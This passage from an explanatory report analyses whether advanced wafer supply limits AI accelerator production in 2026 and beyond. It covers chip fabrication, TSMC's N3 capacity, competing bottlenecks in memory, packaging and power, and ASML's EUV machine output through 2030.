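# Whether the wafer limit on AI chips can be overcome: new fabs, efficiency and faster inference

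## From silicon wafer to AI inference

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Accelerators are used for training, in which a developer creates a model from data, and for inference, in which the finished model produces output for its users. That output is usually measured in tokens, units of text that are each roughly three quarters of an English word.

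Accelerators are made in factories called fabs, on silicon discs called wafers that are 300 mm across and each yield many chips. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators but own no fabs, so they order from a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity. In 2026 TSMC's most advanced lines could not keep up with orders. This created a wafer limit, meaning that the supply of advanced wafers, more than money, electrical power or demand, determines how many AI chips the world makes.

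Companies could get more inference despite a limit on wafers by building fabs, shifting wafers from phones to AI, designing chips that do more with the same silicon, or running models that need less computing. These methods act at different stages between a blank wafer and a token, so the report describes those stages first.

### Making the chip

TSMC labels its generations of manufacturing technology N7, N5, N3 and N2. A smaller number means a newer process with more densely packed transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Nvidia's 2026 generation of accelerators, Rubin, uses N3.

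A wafer begins as a slice of a silicon ingot, polished until it is extremely smooth. Machines then build the circuit on it layer by layer. Li (2023) describes this cycle in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, written for ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important of these machines. One tool deposits a thin film of material, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a kind of stencil, to copy a pattern into the resist. Etching then opens channels that follow the pattern, and a beam of ions may alter how well parts of the silicon conduct electricity. The remaining resist then comes off, and the next layer begins.

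Lithography determines how small the transistors can be. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the machine's optics shrink the pattern and print it on one patch of the wafer, then the machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints the pattern again. Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the patch measures 26 by 33 mm. An ordinary chip can be no larger than this, because it is the most a single exposure can cover.

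According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the layers with the smallest features, and older deep-ultraviolet machines print the coarser ones. Only ASML makes EUV machines. By Patel's count, an N3 wafer needs about 70 masks, about 20 of which need EUV. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometers.

When the last layer is done, the fab tests the wafer and a saw cuts it into separate pieces called dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the yield at 50–85% on advanced processes. Large dies are at the lower end of that range because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect.

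To run a large model, a working die needs fast access to the model's numbers. The next step, advanced packaging, therefore puts the die beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. TSMC's version of this packaging is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* says CoWoS places the die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, has two large compute dies and eight HBM stacks in one package, I-Connect007 reports. A failure at this stage is expensive because the good dies and memory already in the package are scrapped too.

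Epoch AI combines these steps in a formula that divides the number of chips by dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield to get the number of wafers needed. As a rough example, a wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, and a die of the maximum size takes up 858. Dividing the areas gives 82 dies, but about 60 is more realistic because rectangular dies don't fill a round wafer and its edge is unusable. With a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 95%, about 40 of them end up in working products, enough for 20 accelerators with two dies each.

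The finished packages go onto boards, which go into racks with ordinary processors, network switches and cooling. A Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs and, according to TechPowerUp (2025), draws about 128 kilowatts. A large data center holds thousands of these racks.

### How long the route takes

For 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a logic die, the part that computes, leaves fabrication roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships and is packaged roughly 8 weeks before. Its newer *Methodology* puts the time from fabrication to shipping at 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, counting from the day the wafer is complete, while its *FAQ* for the same data gives 12. The packaging estimate is still 8 weeks.

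Time inside the fab comes on top of the 10 weeks. Processing a wafer takes 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 for advanced processes, according to a Semiconductor Industry Association text published by EMSNow. Adding this to Epoch AI's 10 weeks gives 24 to 30, so a blank wafer that enters an N3 line in January becomes a shippable accelerator in June or July. *From Latency to Reaction*, an analysis by the chip industry's trade association SEMI, finds that the average time a wafer spends in a fab has lengthened since 2020.

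Half a year is short compared with the time it takes to add capacity. According to Patel, a fab takes two to three years to build and a data center takes less than one, with Amazon finishing some in eight months. Companies can therefore fix a shortage of data centers much sooner than a shortage of fabs.

### What sets the number of tokens

The whole route reduces to one line of arithmetic:

tokens per year = wafers × share used for AI × working chips per wafer × computing per chip × share of time in use ÷ computing per token

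"Computing per chip" is the amount of computation a chip could do in a year of running a model nonstop. It is lower than the figure on the data sheet whenever memory or the links between chips deliver data too slowly. "Share of time in use" counts only inference, because a chip busy with training produces no tokens for users. For a single year's wafers, the result is the number of tokens per year that their chips add once they are running.

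| Term | What could raise tokens through it |
|---|---|
| Wafers | New fabs, more lithography machines, quicker production in existing fabs, output from older processes and rival manufacturers |
| Share used for AI | Phone and PC makers giving up wafers, for example because AI companies outbid them |
| Working chips per wafer | Higher yields, smaller dies |
| Computing per chip | Better designs, faster memory, arithmetic with fewer digits |
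| Share of time in use | Better scheduling, prices that move work to idle hours |
| Computing per token | Smaller models, models that use only part of themselves for each token, better software |

Because the terms multiply, improving three of them by 30% each produces 2.2 times as many tokens. Some terms have less room to improve than others. AI's share of wafers and the manufacturing yield cannot exceed 100%, so if AI already takes 60% of wafers, giving it the rest multiplies tokens by at most 1.67, and raising a 70% yield multiplies them by at most 1.43. The number of wafers, computing per chip and computing per token have only physical and economic limits.

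The terms also affect each other. A larger die provides more computing per chip but leaves room for fewer chips on each wafer, so total computing per wafer may increase little. Whether a chip that is twice as fast eases the wafer limit therefore depends on how much silicon it uses.

### From wafers to gigawatts

AI companies often count chips by the electricity they draw. A gigawatt of chips is the number that a one-gigawatt data center can run. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, plus about 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.

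In the second quarter of 2026 TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 N3 wafers a month, according to supply-chain sources cited by TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology. Taking 165,000 as a round middle value:

- 165,000 wafers a month × 12 = 1.98 million wafers a year
- 1.98 million ÷ 55,000 = 36 gigawatts a year, if every N3 wafer went to AI
- 36 × 60% = about 22 gigawatts a year, at roughly the AI share that SemiAnalysis expected for 2026

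That share comes from *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) and includes the processors and networking chips in AI systems as well as the accelerators. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) reported in August that N3 output could reach 180,000 wafers a month as early as the fourth quarter, which would raise the 36 gigawatts to 39. Accelerators made from the extra wafers would ship about half a year later, around the middle of 2027.

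Another estimate in Chiam and colleagues provides a rough check on the figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. They calculate that a quarter of the year's 437,000 smartphone wafers on N3, about 109,000, would make around 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, or between six and seven per wafer. At that rate, 55,000 wafers make about 350,000 GPUs. Dividing a gigawatt among them gives 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of everything else in the data center. A Blackwell GPU's share of its rack is about 1.8 kilowatts. Since Rubin is more powerful and data centers also need power for cooling, 2.8 is plausible. But the check is weak because both estimates come from SemiAnalysis.

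Six or seven accelerators per wafer is also far below the 20 in the earlier example. Part of the gap is probably because Rubin's companion processor, its network switches and the chips for its optical links also use N3. Counting only the accelerator's own dies overestimates the number of gigawatts per wafer.

The largest simplification in the 22-gigawatt estimate is counting every AI chip as a Rubin. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell, which TSMC makes on an N5-family process, to ship in larger numbers than Rubin in 2026. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also use N3 wafers, but the number of chips per wafer differs. The same 109,000 smartphone wafers would make about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7, more than twice the number of Rubins. The estimate also depends on there being enough memory. At 170,000 memory wafers per gigawatt, 22 gigawatts would need about 3.7 million a year.

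Gigawatts also measure the electricity chips use rather than the tokens they produce. If a designer halved a chip's power draw and kept its speed, the same wafers would count as half as many gigawatts but produce just as many tokens. The conversion to gigawatts is useful for comparing wafer supply with AI companies' announced plans, which are mostly in gigawatts. The tokens-per-year line is a better guide to inference.

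### Yearly output and installed stock

Even if the world can make only a limited number of chips each year, the number in use can keep growing, because chips from earlier years keep working.

Suppose output stays at 20 gigawatts a year and the stock already in data centers is 40 gigawatts. The stock rises by 50% to 60 gigawatts in the first year, by 33% to 80 in the second, and by 25% to 100 in the third. It is then two and a half times its original size, even though output has not grown. Under the cap, the stock's growth rate falls each year.

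If yearly output stays constant, the stock of chips in service stops growing once as many are retired each year as are added. The stock then equals yearly output times the lifespan of a chip. At 20 gigawatts a year, that is 60 gigawatts if chips last three years, 100 if they last five and 160 if they last eight.

Estimates of a GPU's useful life differ. Patel's cost model writes a GPU off after five years, and he says the investor Michael Burry argues for three or less. Evidence from 2026 favored longer lives. In the keynote of its March conference, NVIDIA (2026) said that cloud prices were rising for Ampere, a generation it had begun shipping about six years earlier. The company has an interest in the claim, but Patel independently reported new contracts of two to three years for the H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip, at higher prices than before. Owners have little reason to switch off a chip that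 still earns more than it costs to run, and a shortage of new chips makes old ones more likely to do so. But an owner short of data center space or power may replace a working chip with one that does more per watt.

Some terms in the tokens-per-year line affect only the output of new chips, while others affect the whole stock. More wafers, a larger AI share, better yields and better designs all work through new chips, so their effect builds up over years. Improvements in time in use or computing per token can apply to every chip already installed. In the example above, doubling output from 20 to 40 gigawatts would raise the stock after the first year by a third, from 60 to 80. Halving the computing per token would double the number of tokens that all 60 gigawatts produce. Patel says that an H100, an older chip, serves more tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than it could of the older and weaker GPT-4,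 because the newer model uses fewer of its parameters for each token.

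## Why wafers ran short in 2026, and whether they are the tightest limit

By early 2026, AI companies were competing for every N3 wafer TSMC could make. A year earlier, it was reasonable to think that wafers would stay plentiful. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) judged wafer production "very unlikely" to hold back AI chips over the following three years and expected packaging and memory to be the limits.

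### Why wafers looked plentiful

Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and increased production a factor of 1.65.

Dean based the 1.65 on packaging and HBM. He expected suppliers of both to double their output each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer chips need more difficult packaging and taller memory stacks.

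Wafers seemed to have far more room. By his estimate, AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 output in 2023, and according to some reports those lines were running at only 70% of capacity. He calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of the two processes' capacity by 2027. That figure excluded new capacity, which he estimated would add about 15% a year. He expected wafers to become a limit only after 2027, when they would slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25 times a year.

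Much of this held up at first. Doubling 3% each year from 2023 gives 12% in 2025, which matches Epoch AI's later estimate for that year. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold during 2025, close to the doubling Dean expected.

Dean measured AI's needs against N5 and N3 together, as if they formed a single pool, even though he knew that Nvidia's Rubin would probably use N3. That assumption failed because a designer has to adapt a chip to a particular process, so a company whose new chip needs N3 can't use a free N5 line. He also counted only accelerators, although the processors and network chips around them need advanced wafers too.

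### Packaging and memory were the limits in 2025

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, meaning those made on 3–5 nm processes.

Epoch AI first infers how many chips each company sold from its revenue and average prices. For Nvidia and AMD, it adds the chips and parts that went into inventory. It then uses die sizes, yields and the amount of memory per chip to calculate the quantity of components used.

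Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component separately:

- **Logic wafers:** TSMC's revenue from these processes, divided by estimated wafer prices and scaled up to include other manufacturers, gives 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.
- **Packaging:** Analysts' figures for monthly CoWoS capacity give 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.
- **HBM:** Market estimates from Micron, one of the three big memory makers, give about $31.6 billion.

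Because these components go into a chip months before it ships, Epoch AI counts each component's supply from an earlier period. For 2025's chips, it counts the wafer supply from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Epoch AI then runs the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain number from a range, and reports the median result.

The result depends on the accuracy of the inferred chip sales, and leaving out Google's and Amazon's inventories probably makes their shares slightly too low. But such errors are unlikely to account for the gap between 12% and 90%.

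The gap shows where AI companies could find more supply. In 2025 they could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, who used most of them. Almost no one besides AI companies used CoWoS, so more packaging had to come from new capacity. But a 90% share doesn't by itself prove a shortage, because CoWoS lines exist largely to serve AI chips, and AI's share would be high even if some lines were idle.

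### How N3 became scarce

The N3 process mainly served phones and PCs until 2026, when the main accelerator designers started using it at almost the same time. Chiam and colleagues list Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and v8, Amazon's Trainium3 and parts of AMD's MI400, with Meta's chips following in smaller numbers. Supporting chips, such as Rubin's companion processor Vera, added to the demand.

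By one estimate, AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which would leave 14% for phones and PCs even though TSMC is adding capacity. Part of that change is planned, because phone makers are moving to N2 anyway.

These shares are not comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, which is the share of all 3–5 nm wafers used for accelerators alone. The 60% is a share of N3 wafers only, and it includes processors and network chips. At the second quarter's capacity, 60% of N3 is around 1.2 million wafers a year, roughly a third of the 3–5 nm supply that Epoch AI counted for 2025. AI's use of advanced wafers therefore grew very quickly, but much of the jump from 12% to 60% comes from measuring it against a smaller total.

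TSMC had not prepared for the change. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. The spare capacity that Dean noted had probably given it little reason to hurry. TSMC also had a policy of not adding capacity to a process that had reached its planned size, but it has now dropped that policy for N3.

More money could not fix the problem quickly because TSMC had no spare space in its cleanrooms, the sealed halls with filtered air that house a fab's machines. Chiam and colleagues expected cleanroom space to fall short of demand for the next two years. In the meantime, TSMC was getting extra wafers from its existing lines. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 to run above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC was moving some production steps to other fabs.

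Demand was also rising quickly. Anthropic added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February 2026, largely from its coding agent. Chiam and colleagues think it would have added more with more computing power. Every small GPU cluster they asked about was already taken.

### What TSMC said during 2026

TSMC discusses supply with investors every quarter, and during 2026 its forecasts for sales rose each time.

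| Month | Forecast for 2026 sales growth, in US dollars | View of supply |
|---|---|---|
| January | Close to 30% | Very tight, with hard work needed in 2026 and 2027 to narrow the gap |
| April | Above 30% | Expected to remain very tight |
| July | Slightly above 40% | A "very big" gap between demand and supply |
| October | About 44% | Tighter in 2027 than in 2026 |

In January, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, admitted he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. According to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he had spent months questioning cloud companies about their finances and what they gained from AI. TSMC was about to make very large investments to meet that demand, though accelerators had brought in only a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025.

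By April he was more confident. He said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab, once built, needs another one or two years to reach full production. TSMC announced three more N3 fabs, but the first would not start volume production until 2027.

At a shareholder meeting in June, Wei described the shortage as extending far beyond TSMC. "Restrictions are everywhere," he said (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). AI companies needed memory, packaging, testing, cooling and power as well as logic chips, and TSMC itself was short of chipmaking equipment.

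Nobody outside TSMC knows how large the wafer gap is. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst told Wei that the market assumed demand for N3 and newer processes was 30–50% above supply, and asked whether the true figure was higher. Wei declined to give a number and warned against adding up customers' requests. Each customer honestly reports an ambitious plan, he said, but "all the truth together is not a truth," because they can't all succeed. So some of the apparent shortage is probably demand that would disappear if wafers became available.

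In October TSMC raised its growth forecast again but left capital spending unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). AI stocks were falling at the time because investors were worried about financing and power. TSMC responded that demand still exceeded supply even after accounting for these concerns, and that it expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow in the longer term, because customers were still raising their requests while TSMC expanded, according to 郑 (2026) in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*.

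Sales growth of 44% doesn't mean 44% more wafers. TSMC said in October that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, N3 rose from 30% to 33% of wafer revenue while the company's total revenue rose by 16%. This implies that N3 revenue grew by about 28% in three months, much faster than any reported growth in N3 capacity. Prices, fuller production lines and the timing of shipments must explain much of the difference.

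TSMC gains from telling investors that demand is strong, but it also raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and it would be left with idle fabs if it were wrong. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (December 4, 2026) reports that Broadcom, a TSMC customer that helps Google and others design their accelerators, needs more wafers than TSMC can supply. According to the article, Broadcom is also short of optical components and circuit boards, and wafers and packaging will probably stay tight through 2027 and 2028.

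So wafers really were scarce in 2026. Whether they were the scarcest input is harder to say.

### The case for memory

HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory (DRAM), and the ratio approaches four with HBM4, which suppliers began shipping in 2026. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to rise further in 2027. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin chips already needs three memory wafers for every N3 wafer.

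Each new accelerator also needs more memory than the last. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the original Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, has about four times as much as Rubin. If HBM output doubled while memory per accelerator quadrupled, there would be enough HBM for only half as many accelerators.

Suppliers now have less reason to switch production to HBM. HBM used to earn them much more than ordinary memory, but the shortage has raised ordinary memory prices so much that profit margins on ordinary memory now match or exceed those on HBM contracts. AI companies would probably have to pay more to get additional HBM. Chiam and colleagues expect this to become clearer in 2027, when the next round of price negotiations concludes.

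Weak sales of phones and PCs would help only a little. The authors calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 7% of all DRAM, measured in bits, equal to nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the freed wafers would produce only about 20–27% more HBM. A 10% fall, which is closer to what the authors expect, would allow about 8–11% more. Memory makers have probably already planned for a fall of that size.

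The same numbers are also evidence against memory being the tightest limit. They imply that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM bits, and therefore 22% to 28% of DRAM wafers. About three quarters of DRAM wafers go to other uses, so AI companies could buy many more if they paid enough. They have much less room to do this on N3, where AI's share is heading for 86%. But not all the other DRAM is available, because AI servers also use large amounts of ordinary DRAM. Each Vera processor in a Rubin rack comes with three times as much as its predecessor.

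Judging by prices, memory seems scarcer than wafers. In July Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin; TSMC's was 67.7%. But TSMC avoids large price increases because it wants its customers to survive and to trust it, so wafer prices reflect scarcity less than memory prices do.

Memory and logic are also harder to separate than they used to be. Each HBM stack sits on a base die, a chip that controls the stack. TSMC makes some base dies on N3, so making more HBM can require more N3 wafers.

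### The case for packaging

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues called packaging tight but easing. They reasoned that TSMC had no incentive to build packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make. Customers also had alternatives, such as the packaging companies ASE and Amkor or Intel's competing technology, EMIB.

By July the situation looked worse. Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and that the shortfall was larger in packaging and testing than in wafer production. Test machines were also in short supply. The same month, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that advanced wafers and CoWoS were both tight enough to send customers to other suppliers.

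The most telling evidence is that Wei welcomed Intel's EMIB as an alternative because it would let customers package more of TSMC's wafers, and so help TSMC's main business. That makes sense only if a lack of packaging was holding back wafer sales, at least for some customers. Companies are rarely pleased when a rival takes orders, so his statement is more believable than a general complaint about tight supply.

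But a packaging shortage should be easier to end than a wafer shortage. TSMC planned to spend 70–80% of its 2026 capital budget on advanced wafer processes and 10–20% on packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined, so doubling spending on packaging would cost much less. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2025, whereas nobody expects N3 wafer capacity to double in a year. So even if packaging was the tightest limit in mid-2026, it may not remain so for long.

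### The case for power

A finished accelerator needs a data center and electricity to run. Chiam and colleagues list data center power among the constraints that came before the silicon shortage, and power could become a constraint again if chip production grows.

Dean forecast that AI would use about 60 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2027, including 50 in the United States. That would be only about 3.5% of US generating capacity, which he expected to grow from 1,280 to 1,350 gigawatts. But all the AI computing in the world needed roughly 10 gigawatts in early 2025, so AI's use in the US would have to rise by at least 40 gigawatts, equal to more than half of the new capacity. His figures already include the gains chip designers can make in computing per watt.

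The cloud companies told TSMC that power was not their main problem. Wei said in January that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and had asked him to solve the silicon bottleneck before anything else. They wanted more wafers from him, so they had a reason to describe their preparations favorably.

TSMC has since gathered its own evidence. In July Wei said TSMC was checking the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centers to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to examine construction and power supply in the US, and their reports were good, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. TSMC has a strong interest in getting this right, because customers with large stocks of unused chips would soon stop ordering.

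An installed GPU already has both a chip and an electricity supply, so its rent would rise if either were scarce. Rising rents for older GPUs, which many people cite as evidence of a chip shortage, therefore do not show whether chips or power are the tighter limit. New chips piling up or selling at a discount would be a better sign of a power shortage, and TSMC's checks were designed to detect this.

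Electricity can limit chipmaking too. When asked about power for data centers, Wei said he worried first about having enough electricity in Taiwan to expand his fabs. In April, during a conflict in the Middle East, TSMC said that Taiwan had secured liquefied natural gas through at least May and that the company expected no disruption in the near term. In July, the chips that regulate electricity in data centers were also in short supply. These chips are made with much older processes, which otherwise had spare capacity.

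### When several inputs are short at once

By late 2026 wafers, memory and packaging were probably all close to limiting output, while power was further from being a limit. An accelerator needs all of them, so the scarcest one limits total output.

Suppose that in one year there are enough wafers for 22 gigawatts of chips, enough memory for 23, enough packaging for 21 and enough power for 28. These numbers are invented, but they show how little one improvement can achieve:

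| Supplies that rise by 30% | Chips the world can run | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 gigawatts | – |
| Wafers | 21 gigawatts | None |
| Packaging | 22 gigawatts | 5% |
| Wafers and packaging | 23 gigawatts | 10% |
| Wafers, packaging and memory | 27 gigawatts | 30% |

A 30% increase in wafers achieves nothing on its own, but without it the other two increases would yield only 5%. This also explains why Wei, memory buyers and Broadcom could each name a different bottleneck without contradicting one another, since each was describing the input that limited their own plans.

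The limits are close together because each supplier tries to build only as much as its customers can use, and those customers are limited by whatever else is scarce. TSMC planned its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it expected to make. If wafer output grew faster than planned, packaging would soon fall behind, but TSMC would then have a reason to build more of it.

Real supply chains are more flexible than the one in the example. A designer can give each chip less memory, accept a different kind of packaging or keep selling an older chip made on N5. These substitutions usually reduce performance somewhat. Redesigning a chip also takes time, so the example is roughly right in the short run but too pessimistic over several years.

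Over those years, the important difference between the inputs is how long each takes to expand. Packaging has alternative suppliers and needs less capital. A data center is much quicker to build than a fab, although arranging its power can take longer than building it. Advanced wafers and memory depend on new cleanrooms, which take years to build. Wafers may not be the tightest limit in every quarter, but they and memory are likely to be among the last limits to ease.

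The first term in the tokens-per-year calculation, wafers, should therefore count only the wafers that can become working systems with the available memory, packaging and power. New fabs, and wafers diverted from phones, raise output only if those other supplies grow too. Software that needs less computing per token can raise output without that growth, because it gets more tokens from systems that are already built and powered.

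## The case that lithography machines will cap output

Different companies make advanced logic chips and memory chips, but they all depend on ASML's EUV machines. In March 2026 Patel argued that this dependence would make ASML the tightest limit on AI chips by 2028 or 2029. The number of machines would then cap how many gigawatts of chips the world can make in 2030.

### From exposures to gigawatts

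Patel starts by counting how many times EUV machines must expose the wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin chips. The 55,000 N3 wafers need about 20 exposures each, which makes 1.1 million. The 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. He doesn't break down the other 0.9 million, but most must be for memory, at about five exposures per memory wafer.

He then assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

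- 75 × 8,760 hours × 90% = about 590,000 exposures a year
- 2 million ÷ 590,000 = 3.4 machines for each gigawatt of chips a year, which he rounds to 3.5

By Patel's count, chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML would add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and its output would rise to 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to about 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of annual output, that is enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if every machine is used only for AI, which he says will not happen.

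The machines cost $300–400 million each, so the 3.5 needed to make a gigawatt of chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices and chip buyers paid the whole increase on the first year's output, the gigawatt would cost only 2.4% more, and the same machines would then make another gigawatt every year. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) describes price increases that ASML planned and TSMC was resisting. So the argument for a cap depends on ASML and its suppliers being unable to expand quickly even when customers would pay much more.

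### Why the machines are slow to build

An EUV machine has four main parts, and Patel thinks each would be hard to make in much larger numbers. The light source, which comes from San Diego, drops beads of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the bead into the right shape, and the third makes it give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers.

Mirrors from the German optics company Carl Zeiss then direct the light onto the wafer. Each machine has about 18 mirrors, made of many extremely thin layers, and a small defect or error in curvature makes a mirror useless. For 110 machines a year, Zeiss would need to make about 2,000 mirrors. Patel calls the work "artisanal" and guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do it, all of them too specialized for the company to quickly replace them or hire more.

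The other two parts are the stages, the platforms that carry the mask and the wafer. They move in opposite directions, with an acceleration about nine times that of gravity. Each stage has to be accurate to less than 1 nanometer to keep the layers aligned to within about 3 nanometers.

ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes, then reassembles and tests it again. This takes many months. Patel says ASML has more than ten thousand suppliers, including its suppliers' suppliers, and a shortage at any important one could delay production.

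Suppliers are also cautious because they have lived through earlier booms and busts. Patel thinks each company in the chain plans for a little less than its customer wants, so the request that reaches Zeiss is much smaller than the AI companies' original one. This caution may be sensible. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* includes a pessimistic scenario in which ASML's sales stop growing in 2029 and 2030 after its expansion. A supplier that had just doubled its factory would then have expensive equipment standing idle.

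Some suppliers have started to expand anyway. *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Zeiss was expanding production in Germany because its optics were limiting ASML's output.

### ASML's plans grew during 2026

Patel expected output to reach only slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even if the supply chain expanded very aggressively. Four months later, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 low-NA EUV machines in 2026, planned to add 30% in 2027, and was studying another 30% for 2028. NA, or numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. Low-NA machines are the standard kind, and newer high-NA machines print finer patterns.

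The two increases would bring output to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML would reach Patel's 2030 level two years early, although its output for 2026 is slightly below the 70 he assumed. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company could do this in its existing buildings by using its cleanrooms better, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Raising production by 30% a year was evidently easier than Patel believed.

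Demand rose even faster. In July Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, described 85 machines as the balance between what customers wanted and what suppliers could manage. In September Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reported that JPMorgan analysts who had met Dassen said ASML was looking for ways to make more than 110 in 2028. When ASML published its third-quarter results on October 14, Fouquet said planned supply would "not fully meet" demand in either 2027 or 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) adds that some customers already wanted to discuss orders for 2029 and 2030, and that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on September 8.

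ASML's deliveries were rising too. It sold 67 new lithography machines of all types in the first quarter, 86 in the second and 113 in the third, according to Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Most of these were older deep-ultraviolet models, and quarterly numbers depend on when customers accept delivery, so EUV output did not necessarily rise at the same rate.

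Morningstar says that customers have booked nearly all of ASML's 2027 capacity and have begun making down payments, which is better evidence of demand than forecasts are. Demand in later years is less certain. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that interest in an order is not a sale and that customers can still change their forecasts. Chipmakers who fear a shortage also have a reason to ask for machines early.

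### How many machines there could be in 2030

The table starts from 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range, and assumes that chipmakers retire none of them. It fills in the years he skipped with a steady rise. ASML has no published plan for 2029 and 2030, so the table keeps output at 110 machines in each of those years unless a row gives a different figure.

| Path | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Machines at end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year, all for AI |
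|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 70 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 100 | 705 | 201 |
| ASML's plan | 65 | 85 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 755 | 216 |
| ASML's plan, output doubled in 2030 | 65 | 85 | 110 | 110 | 220 | 865 | 247 |
| ASML's plan, output doubled from 2028 | 65 | 85 | 220 | 220 | 220 | 1,085 | 310 |

ASML's plan raises production of lithography machines in 2028 by about a quarter over Patel's forecast, but the total number of machines in 2030 is only 7% higher. Even doubling production in 2030 raises that total by only 15%, because it adds 110 machines to 755 others.

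The effect on chips made in 2030 would be smaller still. Machines that arrive evenly through the year would run for an average of six months that year, even if each one started on the day it arrived. The doubling would add no more than 55 machine-years, or 16 gigawatts, and reassembly takes many months, which would remove much of that gain. Accelerators also ship about half a year after their wafers enter the fab. ASML would need to double its output by around 2028 to make a large difference in 2030, and it announced nothing close to that in 2026.

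Similarly, if ASML missed its 2028 target and stayed at 85 machines a year, the total would be 680, only 10% below the plan. Patel's 200 gigawatts is therefore not very sensitive to how many machines ASML makes. It depends much more on what each machine can do and who uses it.

### How fast the machines work

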